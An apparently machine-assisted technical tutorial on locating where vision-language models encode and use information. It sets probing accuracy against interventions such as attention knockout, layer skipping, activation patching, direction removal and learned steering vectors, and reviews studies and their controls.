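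It is also unclear how much the model's behaviour changed. Patching the later layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but two standard measures of the shift in next-token probabilities were around $10^{-8}$. The study shows that a late difference reaches the final layer, but this doesn't quite show that the model uses it.

The layer 8 peak comes from only 56 examples, two from each conversation. Random guessing among four levels gives 25% accuracy, but the conversations don't pair the levels evenly. Based on the list of pairings, a probe that used only a character's own level, which the system prompt describes, could guess the partner's level correctly 43% of the time. The peak accuracy of 79% is well above that, so the early signal is probably real. Okamoto and Sarti warn that the exact peak isn't reliable with so little data.

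Much smaller models show the same separation between what probes can read and what the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied two-layer models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth early on, but it may just be a by-product, because removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect. Blocking a single attention link to the bracket at the top of the stack, however, ruined the model's performance.

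Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between the two image routes of BAGEL and Janus-Pro, one for understanding images and one for generating them. They tested both models on text-only puzzles. Weakening the direction that separates text from images on the generation route lowered accuracy on spatial puzzles by 16.8 percentage points more than on logic puzzles in BAGEL, and by 8.0 points more in Janus-Pro. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding route, but removing directions there hurt performance broadly and never affected spatial puzzles specifically.

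### Evidence that reaches the decoder and doesn't help

Some information remains readable at the last layer without improving the model's answer. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) probed five multimodal models at four depths. In Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at the last layer identified which of 40 speakers was talking 55.6% of the time, 22 times the chance rate and only slightly below the 60.5% at the connector's output. Between the same two points, the score for identifying words in the recording rose from 27.9% to 53.5%.

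Billa argues that a decoder trained mainly on text can't make good use of variation that text doesn't have. To test this, Billa removed the directions along which the connector's output varies at least twice as much as text does, then measured the decoder's loss on its target text, where a lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | Variance removed | Change in loss | Change with as many random directions |
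|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Ultravox | 63.6% | −1.4% | +0.3% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | 71.0% | −11.1% | −5.1% |

Qwen2-Audio can do without nearly all the variance in its audio input. The biggest improvement was in the image model Prismatic, but it is harder to interpret because removing random directions produced almost half of the gain.

These results don't show that speaker identity itself interferes. Billa chose the directions for their variance, not for how much speaker information they carry, and a voice could be readable from directions with very little variance. The loss also measures text prediction, which rarely depends on who is talking.

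A second experiment on Ultravox gives stronger evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't use. A probe at the last layer identified the speaker's emotion, out of six, with 55.7% accuracy, but when asked directly, the model was right only 17.3% of the time and mostly answered "neutral". Billa then used emotion questions to train small additions to the language model's attention weights, and left the encoder and connector unchanged. The model's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the probe's rose only to 63.2%. Most of the information the model needed was evidently already in its hidden states, and training taught the model to use it.

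The probe averaged over the whole sequence, though, while the model generates its answer from the last position. The emotion could therefore have been readable at the audio positions without reaching the last one.

Two studies from 2026 examined how often readable information goes unused when a vision model gets an answer wrong. Veikherman and colleagues applied their probe, which detects an object and its true colour, material or shape, to the errors of two models. It found this evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

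Because the probe itself makes mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the probe then failed to find the evidence. If $m$ is the failure rate on the original pictures and $m_-$ the rate on the noisy ones, the share of errors with usable evidence is at least

$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

This gives 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%, which implies that the probe failed on about 69% of the noisy pictures. The bound assumes that the probe fails at least that often when the evidence is missing. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and it would be false if the probe often guessed an object's colour from its surroundings, which the noise left intact.

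Veikherman and colleagues also strengthened the attention from every text token to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with readable evidence remained. Some of that evidence may come too late to affect the answer. In Qwen, colour became much easier to read near the last layer, where image tokens have few layers left to influence the answer. The colour must have been present earlier in another form, which the text positions may not have been able to use.

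Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested models on edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got the count right for 138 of 197 unedited pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. Small nonlinear probes read the count from the last prompt token at every layer. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, the probes favoured the correct one at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. These shares are probably a bit high because the probes only had to be right at one of many layers.

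Zhou and colleagues then copied the last token's state from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the familiar number towards the edited one. The shift was 0.301 at the last of the 36 layers, which is the entire difference between the two runs. At the input to layer 27, it was 0.067, or 22% of the total.

They also copied the state halfway through that layer, between the attention step and the feed-forward network. The effect jumped to 0.227 after attention, and the feed-forward network then changed it by −0.003. Neither neighbouring layer showed a comparable jump.

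This could mean that attention brings the decisive information to the last token at layer 27. The patched run still contained the normal picture's image tokens, so a state copied in before layer 27 would receive information about two legs from them, while one copied in later would already contain the information from the edited picture. On this reading, the middle layers did contain the count that the probes found, but the model relied mostly on information that reached the last token later.

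### When readability is what matters

This isn't a problem for some purposes, such as building a detector that flags photographs of red cars. In the first example, a detector at layer 8 would make about 1,600 mistakes in 10,000 photographs, while one at layer 20 would make about 230. Layer 20 is the better choice for the detector, even though layer 8 wrote the information.

The best layer depends on whether the detector is meant to identify what the input contains or predict what the model will do. With the three-legged ostrich, a probe in the middle of the stack may read "three" while the model is about to answer "two", so a middle layer is better for catching the mistake and a late layer for predicting the answer. For Okamoto and Sarti's model, a monitor of the partner's expertise belongs near layer 8, but they recommend changing the model's behaviour in the second half of the stack.

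Detecting unused information can also be useful. Veikherman and colleagues' probe identified errors that were twice as likely to respond to stronger attention, so it could help decide when a correction is worth trying.

### Probing what each layer writes

Researchers who want to know where information was written can start by using the same saved runs to report where accuracy first rises as well as where it peaks. In the brightness example, accuracy jumps from 50% to 84% at layer 8, which is where the information was written. The rise should be larger than the error of a paired comparison and last for several layers.

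Even the first rise in probe accuracy can come later than the layer where the information first appears. If a fact starts out in a form that a linear probe can't read, like the pair of matching signs, accuracy stays at chance until a later layer converts the fact into a form the probe can read.

It also helps to train separate probes on the attention output $a_i^\ell$ and the feed-forward output $f_i^\ell$, before the model adds them to the stream. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this takes 64 more probes but no extra runs of the model. In the brightness example, a probe on what layer 8 writes scores 100%, because that output contains the colour without the noise, while probes on what layers 9 to 20 write score 50%.

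If the colour first appears in an attention output, it most likely came from another position. If it first appears in a feed-forward output, the feed-forward network probably computed it from information already at that position.

A probe can read the colour from a layer's output even when the layer doesn't strengthen the colour signal. A layer that deletes the colour has to write its opposite. If the stream holds +1 for red cars and −1 for the others, the layer might write −0.8 and +0.8. A probe on that output scores 100%, although the layer has shrunk the signal in the stream from 1 to 0.2. A layer may also write the colour too faintly to make a difference.

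Measuring each contribution solves both problems. Let $u$ be the direction of the difference of means at the peak layer $p$, scaled to length 1. Let $\Delta^{\ell}$ be the average hidden state of the red cars minus that of the others, and let $\Delta_a^k$ and $\Delta_f^k$ be the same differences for the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $k$. Because the outputs simply add up,

$$u^\top \Delta^{p} = u^\top \Delta^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \left( u^\top \Delta_a^{k} + u^\top \Delta_f^{k} \right)$$

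In the brightness example, the left-hand side is 2, the distance from −1 to +1. Layer 8 contributes all of it, and layers 9 to 20 contribute nothing. A layer that deletes the colour contributes a negative amount. The sum is exact only for the hidden states as the model adds them up, before any final normalisation. It also covers only one direction, so it misses a layer that stores the colour along another direction for a later layer to convert to this one.

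*Conditional probing* (2021) presents another way to measure what a layer adds. It trains one probe on a baseline together with the new hidden state, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the new state, then takes the difference in their scores. With layer $\ell - 1$ as the baseline, the difference measures how much layer $\ell$ helps a probe that already has layer $\ell - 1$ as input.

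That can still give credit to the wrong layer. If $s$ is the colour signal and $n$ the brightness, the stream holds $s + n$ after layer 8 and $s + n/2$ after layer 20. A probe that sees both can calculate

$$2\left(s + \tfrac{n}{2}\right) - (s + n) = s$$

and score 100%, compared with 84% from layer 8 alone. The 16-point gain would go to layers that wrote only about brightness.

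## Checking the layer with interventions

After a layer profile suggests a layer, the researcher can test it with an intervention: changing something inside the model at that depth, letting the remaining layers run, and measuring how the answer changes. The claims that the result can support depend on the type of intervention.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
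| Attention knockout | Blocks attention between chosen tokens | Information that the answer needs moves between those tokens in these layers |
| Layer skipping | Carries the image tokens past several layers unchanged | The model needs these layers to process the image or pass it on |
| Patching and swapping | Replaces states with those from another input | The answer depends on what those states contain |
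| Removing a direction | Deletes one component of the hidden state | Later layers use that component |
| Adding a learned vector | Trains a vector that changes the answer | States at this depth can control the answer |

### Blocking attention between tokens

In an attention step, token $t$ reads from token $s$ with a weight

$$w_{ts} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d} + M_{ts}\right)}{\sum_r \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d} + M_{tr}\right)}$$

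where $q_t$ and $k_s$ are the vectors that attention compares and $d$ is their length. Normally $M_{ts}$ is 0 for earlier tokens and $-\infty$ for later ones. Attention knockout also sets it to $-\infty$ for the links under test, which makes their weights zero. To test whether the car's colour reaches the question, the researcher blocks every link in which a question token reads from an image token.

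The order of the two indices matters. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues describe the method correctly in words, but their printed formula reverses the indices, so it would stop image tokens from attending to the question. Causal attention already prevents that when the image comes first, so code that followed the formula literally would change nothing, and the researcher might conclude that no information moves. A simple check is to block all text tokens from attending to the image at every layer, which should make the model perform as badly as it does without an image.

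Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied knockout to four LLaVA models, using six types of question with about 920 examples each. They kept only the examples that a model answered correctly, blocked links in a window of layers, and measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer:

$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "red" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the relative change is −75%. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the relative change is −33%, even though the model still answers "red". The measure can therefore detect effects too small to change the answer, but it doesn't show how many answers changed.

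They found that image information reaches the text in two steps. In the lower layers, question tokens receive general information from the whole image. In the middle layers, they receive information about the objects relevant to the question. The higher layers then carry the combined result to the last position. A probe for the car's colour could therefore peak at an earlier layer on the question tokens than on the last token.

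*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found direct flow only to the role tokens and the final token, but it blocked text tokens one at a time. If several question tokens carry the colour, blocking any one of them changes little, so the two results may be compatible.

Knockout also increases the remaining attention weights, because the weights must still add up to one. If a token gives 60% of its attention to the image, blocking the image multiplies all its other weights by 1/0.4 = 2.5. Some of the damage could come from this distortion rather than from the missing information. Comparing the effect of blocking the patches that cover the car with the effect of blocking the same number of background patches helps to separate the two causes.

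### Skipping layers for the image tokens

Knockout shows where text tokens read from the image, but the image tokens also change from layer to layer. To test whether those changes matter, Palacios and colleagues copied the image states from one layer to a later one:

$$h_i^{\ell'} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} \quad \text{for every image position } i$$

The skipping experiment also blocked text tokens from attending to the image tokens in the skipped layers. Skipping therefore includes knockout, and the difference between the two results shows how much it matters that those layers process the image tokens.

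They measured average performance on six visual question-answering benchmarks, with 2,000 examples from each. On their scale, 1 is the unmodified model and 0 is the model with the image removed from every layer. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly with the image and 30% without it, a score of 0.9 corresponds to 66%.

Skipping the first six layers left every model above 0.9. Performance fell to chance only when the skip extended from the input to about half the depth of the network. On text-only tasks, however, skipping just a few early layers brought performance close to chance, so text tokens depend on these layers much more than image tokens do.

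A skip that always starts at the input can't show which later layers matter, because most of the performance loss has already occurred by the middle of the network. Removing the image from a window of five layers at a time avoids this problem. This hurt performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B, layer 16 in OneVision-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Removing the image from the earliest windows was as harmless as removing it from the last ones.

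In LLaVA, skipping layers and knockout did damage at about the same depths, so the model seems to process the image and pass it to the text in roughly the same layers. In OneVision, knockout between about layers 6 and 12 did no harm, while skipping those layers did a lot. The image tokens evidently go through some necessary processing there before their information reaches the text, and a probe on the last token would miss this stage completely.

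### How close the probe peaks come

Palacios and colleagues also measured which layers group pictures by class. They asked the model to classify each picture by choosing one of ten lettered options, and took the last token's hidden state. For each example, they calculated what share of its 30 nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. They changed the order of the letters each time so that neighbours couldn't match just because they shared an answer letter.

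Label overlap peaked at about 0.9 and later fell below 0.4 as the hidden states regrouped by answer letter. The researchers also trained logistic probes to predict the correct answer on four other benchmarks and found the layers where accuracy levelled off.

The paper describes the layers with high label overlap as the same ones that matter in the interventions. Putting its numbers side by side, which the paper doesn't do, shows a consistent gap:

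| Model | Worst five-layer window | Label-overlap peak | Answer probe levels off | Gap between window and overlap peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 8 | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| OneVision-4B | 16 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 12 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

A gap in this direction makes sense because the intervention acts on the image tokens, while label overlap is measured at the last token, and information takes some layers to move from one to the other. Someone who used the last-token peak to choose a layer for editing the image tokens would probably choose one that is too late.

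The exact size of the gap means less, because it depends on whether "layer 8" is the first layer of the five-layer window, which would then end at layer 12, or the middle one. The two measurements also used different datasets. They agree closely enough to identify a region, but not a single layer.

Fine-tuning is a third way to compare layers. In LLaVA, training only layers 6 to 16 (counting from 0) kept 98.9% of full performance, while training only the other layers kept 93.7%. In OneVision, training only layers 8 to 25 reached 100.4% of full performance, and training only the rest reached 98.0%.

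The LLaVA gap reflects more than vision, because training the outer layers apparently also damaged the model's general ability. On six text-only benchmarks, the model with trained outer layers kept 91.7% of the fully trained model's performance, compared with 99.4% for the one with trained middle layers. Most of that loss came from two benchmarks, and accuracy on one of them fell from 60.5% to 41.9%. OneVision showed no such loss on text, so its smaller gap of 2.4 points is cleaner evidence.

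Two other results support a role for the middle layers in vision. Training them helped most on benchmarks that are hard to answer without the picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 in both models. When the researchers trained eight-layer windows at different depths, early-to-middle windows worked best, so the number of trained layers can't explain the difference. But fine-tuning shows where changing the weights helps, which may not be where the finished model uses a given fact.

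### Swapping states between inputs

With a red car in run 1 and a blue car in run 2, activation patching makes the edit

$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{run 2}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{run 1})$$

Let $m$ be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". A convenient measure of the effect is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_2}{m_1 - m_2}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the answer from run 1. If $m$ is 4 in run 1, −4 in run 2 and 2 after patching, then $E = 6/8 = 0.75$. The two pictures should differ only in the car's colour, because the patch carries over every other difference as well.

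Patching an image token at layer 10 also changes that token in all later layers. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* uses a narrower edit, which replaces the image's entries in the KV cache at chosen layers with entries from another picture. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, separately for each layer, while the model generates text. After the edit, the generated tokens attend to the other picture at the chosen layers and to the original picture at the rest.

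With this method, the study found that tasks such as counting, reading text in a picture and locating an object each depend mainly on two or three layers. These layers came in a similar order across models, with those for recognition first, then counting, then locating. The results fit with the broader windows that Palacios and colleagues found. An average over six benchmarks mixes many kinds of question, so it could drop over a wide range of layers even if each kind depends on only a few.

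The narrow result also suggests that text tokens don't receive the same fact at many layers. If they received the colour at every layer from 10 to 20, swapping two of those layers would usually leave the answer unchanged. A swap with no effect can therefore mean either that the swapped layers don't matter or that other layers supply the same information.

Swapping has an advantage over knockout and skipping because the replacement comes from a real picture and so resembles what the model normally processes. Knockout measures the effect of cutting the text off from the picture entirely, which never happens in ordinary use.

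### Removing a direction

The edits so far act on whole tokens or links. To test one piece of information, a researcher can remove a single direction $v$ from the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying both sides by $v$ shows what it does:

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1 - \alpha)\,(h \cdot v)$$

If the hidden state's component along $v$ is 3, $\alpha = 1$ reduces it to 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces it to 1.5. Everything orthogonal to $v$ stays the same. If the model's answer changes, later layers depended on the component along $v$, though they may have used only part of the information in it.

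Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this test to check whether multimodal models use a vision-related direction even when they read only text. They calculated the direction as the difference between the average text and image vectors, then removed it while the models solved text-only puzzles. They compared navigation puzzles ("does this route return to the start?") with logic expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic by 5.6. Removing the direction at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, and removing it at any of layers 0 to 4 lowered it by no more than 6. Removing it at layer 20 raised navigation accuracy by 0.8 points.

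The edit at layer 20 caused no loss, but that result comes from a separate run, in which the same edit at layer 5 lowered performance by only 13.2 points. The fair comparison is between these two results. It still points clearly to the early layers, but the size of the effect at layer 5 depends a lot on the experimental setup.

The probe distinguished navigation puzzles from logic expressions with 100% accuracy at every layer, so it couldn't have singled out layer 5. Because the wording of the puzzles reveals the label, this accuracy doesn't show that visual information is readable at every layer.

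A better probe used only navigation puzzles and predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. At layer 5 it was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The directions that Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed were mostly poor at predicting this, so a direction can evidently affect the answer without predicting it well.

The navigation scores need careful interpretation. These are yes/no questions, and Chameleon-7B got only 42.0% right before the edit and 14.4% after it. A model that only lacked the route information could still score about 50% by guessing, so many of the new errors must be missing answers or the result of a strong bias towards the wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changes on such tasks partly reflect shifts in how the model answers, and they base their strongest claims on other tests.

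In one of those tests, the model answers questions about a scene from another person's viewpoint. Removing the direction from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on an easy version with four options, where chance is 25%. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time, so accuracy fell because it chose wrong answers more often.

On BAGEL's understanding route, removing the text–image direction had no selective effect, although a probe limited to that direction distinguished navigation from logic with 73% accuracy at layer 27, clearly better than probes limited to random directions. Removing 16 directions at once lowered scores by 32.3 points on the controls and by only 19.7 on the spatial tasks.

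Qwen3-VL-8B seems to show the reverse. The direction at layer 8 separated navigation from logic with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing it at that layer lowered the score on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and didn't hurt a logic task. The probe and the intervention tested different behaviours, which makes the contrast less surprising. Removing the direction hardly affected navigation in this model, so there was little reason to expect it to identify navigation puzzles. The probe's label should match the behaviour that the intervention measures.

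### Adding a learned vector

Instead of removing something, a researcher can train a vector $\delta$ that pushes the model towards a chosen answer:

$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} + \delta$$

The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only $\delta$. Repeating this at different layers shows where the model is easiest to redirect.

Hua and colleagues tested interventions on pictures with mismatched captions. They used 4,000 examples to train one vector for the image and one for the caption, so that a model asked about the image would describe the caption, and vice versa. They added the vectors either to the content tokens or to the markers around them. On their selectivity scale, −1 means the model always reports the wrong source.

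In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, vectors at the markers pushed selectivity close to −1 across a broad range of early and middle layers. Vectors at the content tokens also pushed it below zero, but less strongly. Both lost much of their effect in later layers. In Gemma-3-12B, the effect was gone by the middle layers, and in InternVL3-14B it lasted longer.

These curves give some idea of where the model uses modality, which a modality probe can't do when its accuracy is already at its ceiling at layer 0. Because the same vector has to work for every example, it can't contain the text of 100 different captions, so it must be changing which source the model draws its answer from.

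The intervention's effect falls in later layers, possibly because the text tokens already contain the needed information by then, so a change to the image or caption comes too late. The tokens may still encode modality in those layers.

A trained vector's success is weak evidence by itself, because the vector can change the answer by altering something that may not normally determine it. Hua and colleagues therefore also trained vectors at the first and last tokens of the prompt. These also caused many mix-ups in Qwen and InternVL, especially in early layers. Vectors at the markers still had the strongest effect at most depths in all three models, so the markers seem particularly important.

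The edits also damaged the models' language. After one edit, Qwen described a plate of food as "A of food on table." The model had switched sources, but the vector had clearly disrupted more than the model's record of where the information came from.

### Controls

Removing any direction might do some harm, so researchers repeat the edit with random directions. This control can be much too easy. In a hidden state with $d$ dimensions, a random direction $r$ of length 1 captures on average

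$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot r)^2\right] = \frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{d}$$

In Chameleon-7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures about 0.02% of the hidden state's squared length on average. The text–image direction at layer 5 captures 0.13%, about five times as much, so removing it changes the hidden state more than removing a random direction does, even with the same $\alpha$.

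A fairer control subtracts a vector of equal length along the random direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this 20 times for layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B. They measured how much worse the edit was for navigation than for logic:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{logic}} - \Delta_{\text{navigation}}$$

The real direction gave 15.2 points, and the random directions averaged −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.6. No random direction came close, so the size of the edit can't explain the result.

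This stricter control matters far more in BAGEL because, on the generation route, the text–image direction captures about half of the squared length at layers 21 to 26, roughly 2,000 times as much as a random direction. But the paper lists equal-sized random edits only for the two Chameleon models, so the finding that ordinary random directions did less harm in BAGEL is weak evidence that the text–image direction is special.

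Unrelated tasks provide another control. The same edit to BAGEL's generation route lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on a school mathematics test and by 25.2 points on a logical-reasoning test, although it had looked selective for spatial puzzles when compared with a small set of controls.

The control tasks should also be about as demanding as the target task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on a puzzle with no spatial content, in which the model must track objects as they are repainted. Removing the direction lowered scores by 20.7 points with three repaints and 52.0 with twelve. Scores on viewpoint questions, which involve no such updates, fell by 32.0 to 42.7 points. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the spatial effect, but the direction clearly isn't only spatial, which a short logic task would not have revealed.

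For layers, the corresponding control is to slide the window of edited layers through the whole stack. Editing only the layer where the probe peaks can show that the layer matters, but not that it matters more than others. A one-layer window may miss information that neighbouring layers also supply. A five-layer window catches more of it, but adjacent windows share four layers, so their results can't separate those layers well. Running both widths shows whether the result depends on window width.

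It also helps to use several values of $\alpha$ and to read some of the model's answers. The researcher should choose the layer and strength on one set of examples and report the result on another, for the same reason that a probe's peak layer shouldn't be chosen on test data.

### When the intervention gives the wrong answer

Chameleon-30B at first appeared not to use the text–image direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated the direction from the model's word and image embeddings, and then from sequences of random image codes. Neither version had a selective effect at any depth they tested.

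They then passed 50 photographs through the model's own image tokenizer, placed them in full prompts with text, and estimated the direction again. Removing the new direction from layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0%, while logic accuracy stayed at about 55%. The new direction had a cosine of only 0.56 with the one estimated from random codes, so the earlier tests had removed the wrong direction.

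Pictures of random pixels also gave a direction that worked, though less strongly than photographs did in those layers. The pictures needed to go through the same steps as in normal use.

Even with the better estimate, layers 24 to 35 seemed inactive. A second test removed a different direction from those layers, the average difference between navigation and logic prompts. This lowered navigation scores by 16.7 points more than logic scores. A null result for one direction therefore doesn't show that the layers are unimportant.

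That second direction did less well on new tasks. The researchers report that it was still selective, with $D$ at 6.3 points, but accuracy on the three new spatial tasks barely changed (0.0, −1.2 and +0.4 points). $D$ was positive because accuracy on the two control tasks rose by 2.4 and 9.6 points. Anyone who uses $D$ should report the target and control changes separately, since $D$ can be positive even when the edit does not harm the target task.

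Emu3 seemed to have two active windows, layers 0 to 7 and layers 24 to 31. Removing the direction in either window hurt navigation more than logic, and the researchers suggest that the two windows hold redundant copies of the same information. That explanation is doubtful, because if either copy were enough, removing only one should do little harm. The effect in the late window also disappeared when the researchers estimated the direction from photographs instead of random image codes ($D$ was 0.0, with a 95% interval from −9.2 to 8.8).

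The result for the early window held, but navigation accuracy there fell from 41.6% to 0%, and logic accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The navigation questions are yes/no, so a model that gets all of them wrong has probably stopped giving usable answers. The result is therefore weaker evidence of selective use than the value of $D$ suggests.

Liquid, another model in the study, shows how suddenly this can happen. Before the edit, it scored 54.8% on both tasks. The researchers removed the direction from layers 21 to 27 at different strengths:

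| Strength ($\alpha$) | Navigation | Logic | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 51.2% | 51.6% | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 44.8% | 50.4% | 5.6 |
| 0.55 | 8.8% | 48.8% | 40.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.0% | 49.2% | 49.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.4% | 0.0% | About 0 |

The difference is largest at a strength of 0.60, but navigation has collapsed completely at that setting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead treat 0.50 as the best setting for this block of layers, and rely mainly on an edit to layer 27 alone.

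A collapse can look like an improvement in the score. Removing a direction from Janus-Pro's understanding route raised its navigation score to 98.4%, because the model answered "Yes" to everything. On logic, it scored 0% and produced repetitive nonsense. Reading a few answers would reveal the collapse.

### What to conclude when the probe and the intervention differ

The table assumes that both tests use the same label or behaviour and that the probe has passed its own controls.

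| Probe | Intervention | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy peaks in a range of layers | Selective damage in the same range | The model uses the information there, though an earlier layer may have written it | Report the range, and probe what each layer writes |
| Peaks a few layers after the worst window | Selective damage | The information may be travelling from image tokens to the token the probe reads | Probe the image and question tokens, and block the links between them and the last token |
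| High at every layer | Selective damage in one range | The label is too easy to locate anything | Use the intervention to choose the layers, and try a harder label |
| Accurate | No effect | The model doesn't use the information there, or the edit missed it | Estimate the direction again from normal inputs, widen the window and try other tokens |
| Accurate | Damage to every task | The edit was too large or removed something general | Lower the strength, and compare with random edits of equal size |
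| Near chance | Selective damage | The label, token or type of probe is wrong, or the edit also removed something else | Try another label and a small nonlinear probe, and test more control tasks |
| Near chance | No effect | There is no evidence that these layers matter for this information | Check that the same edit works at some other depth before ruling them out |
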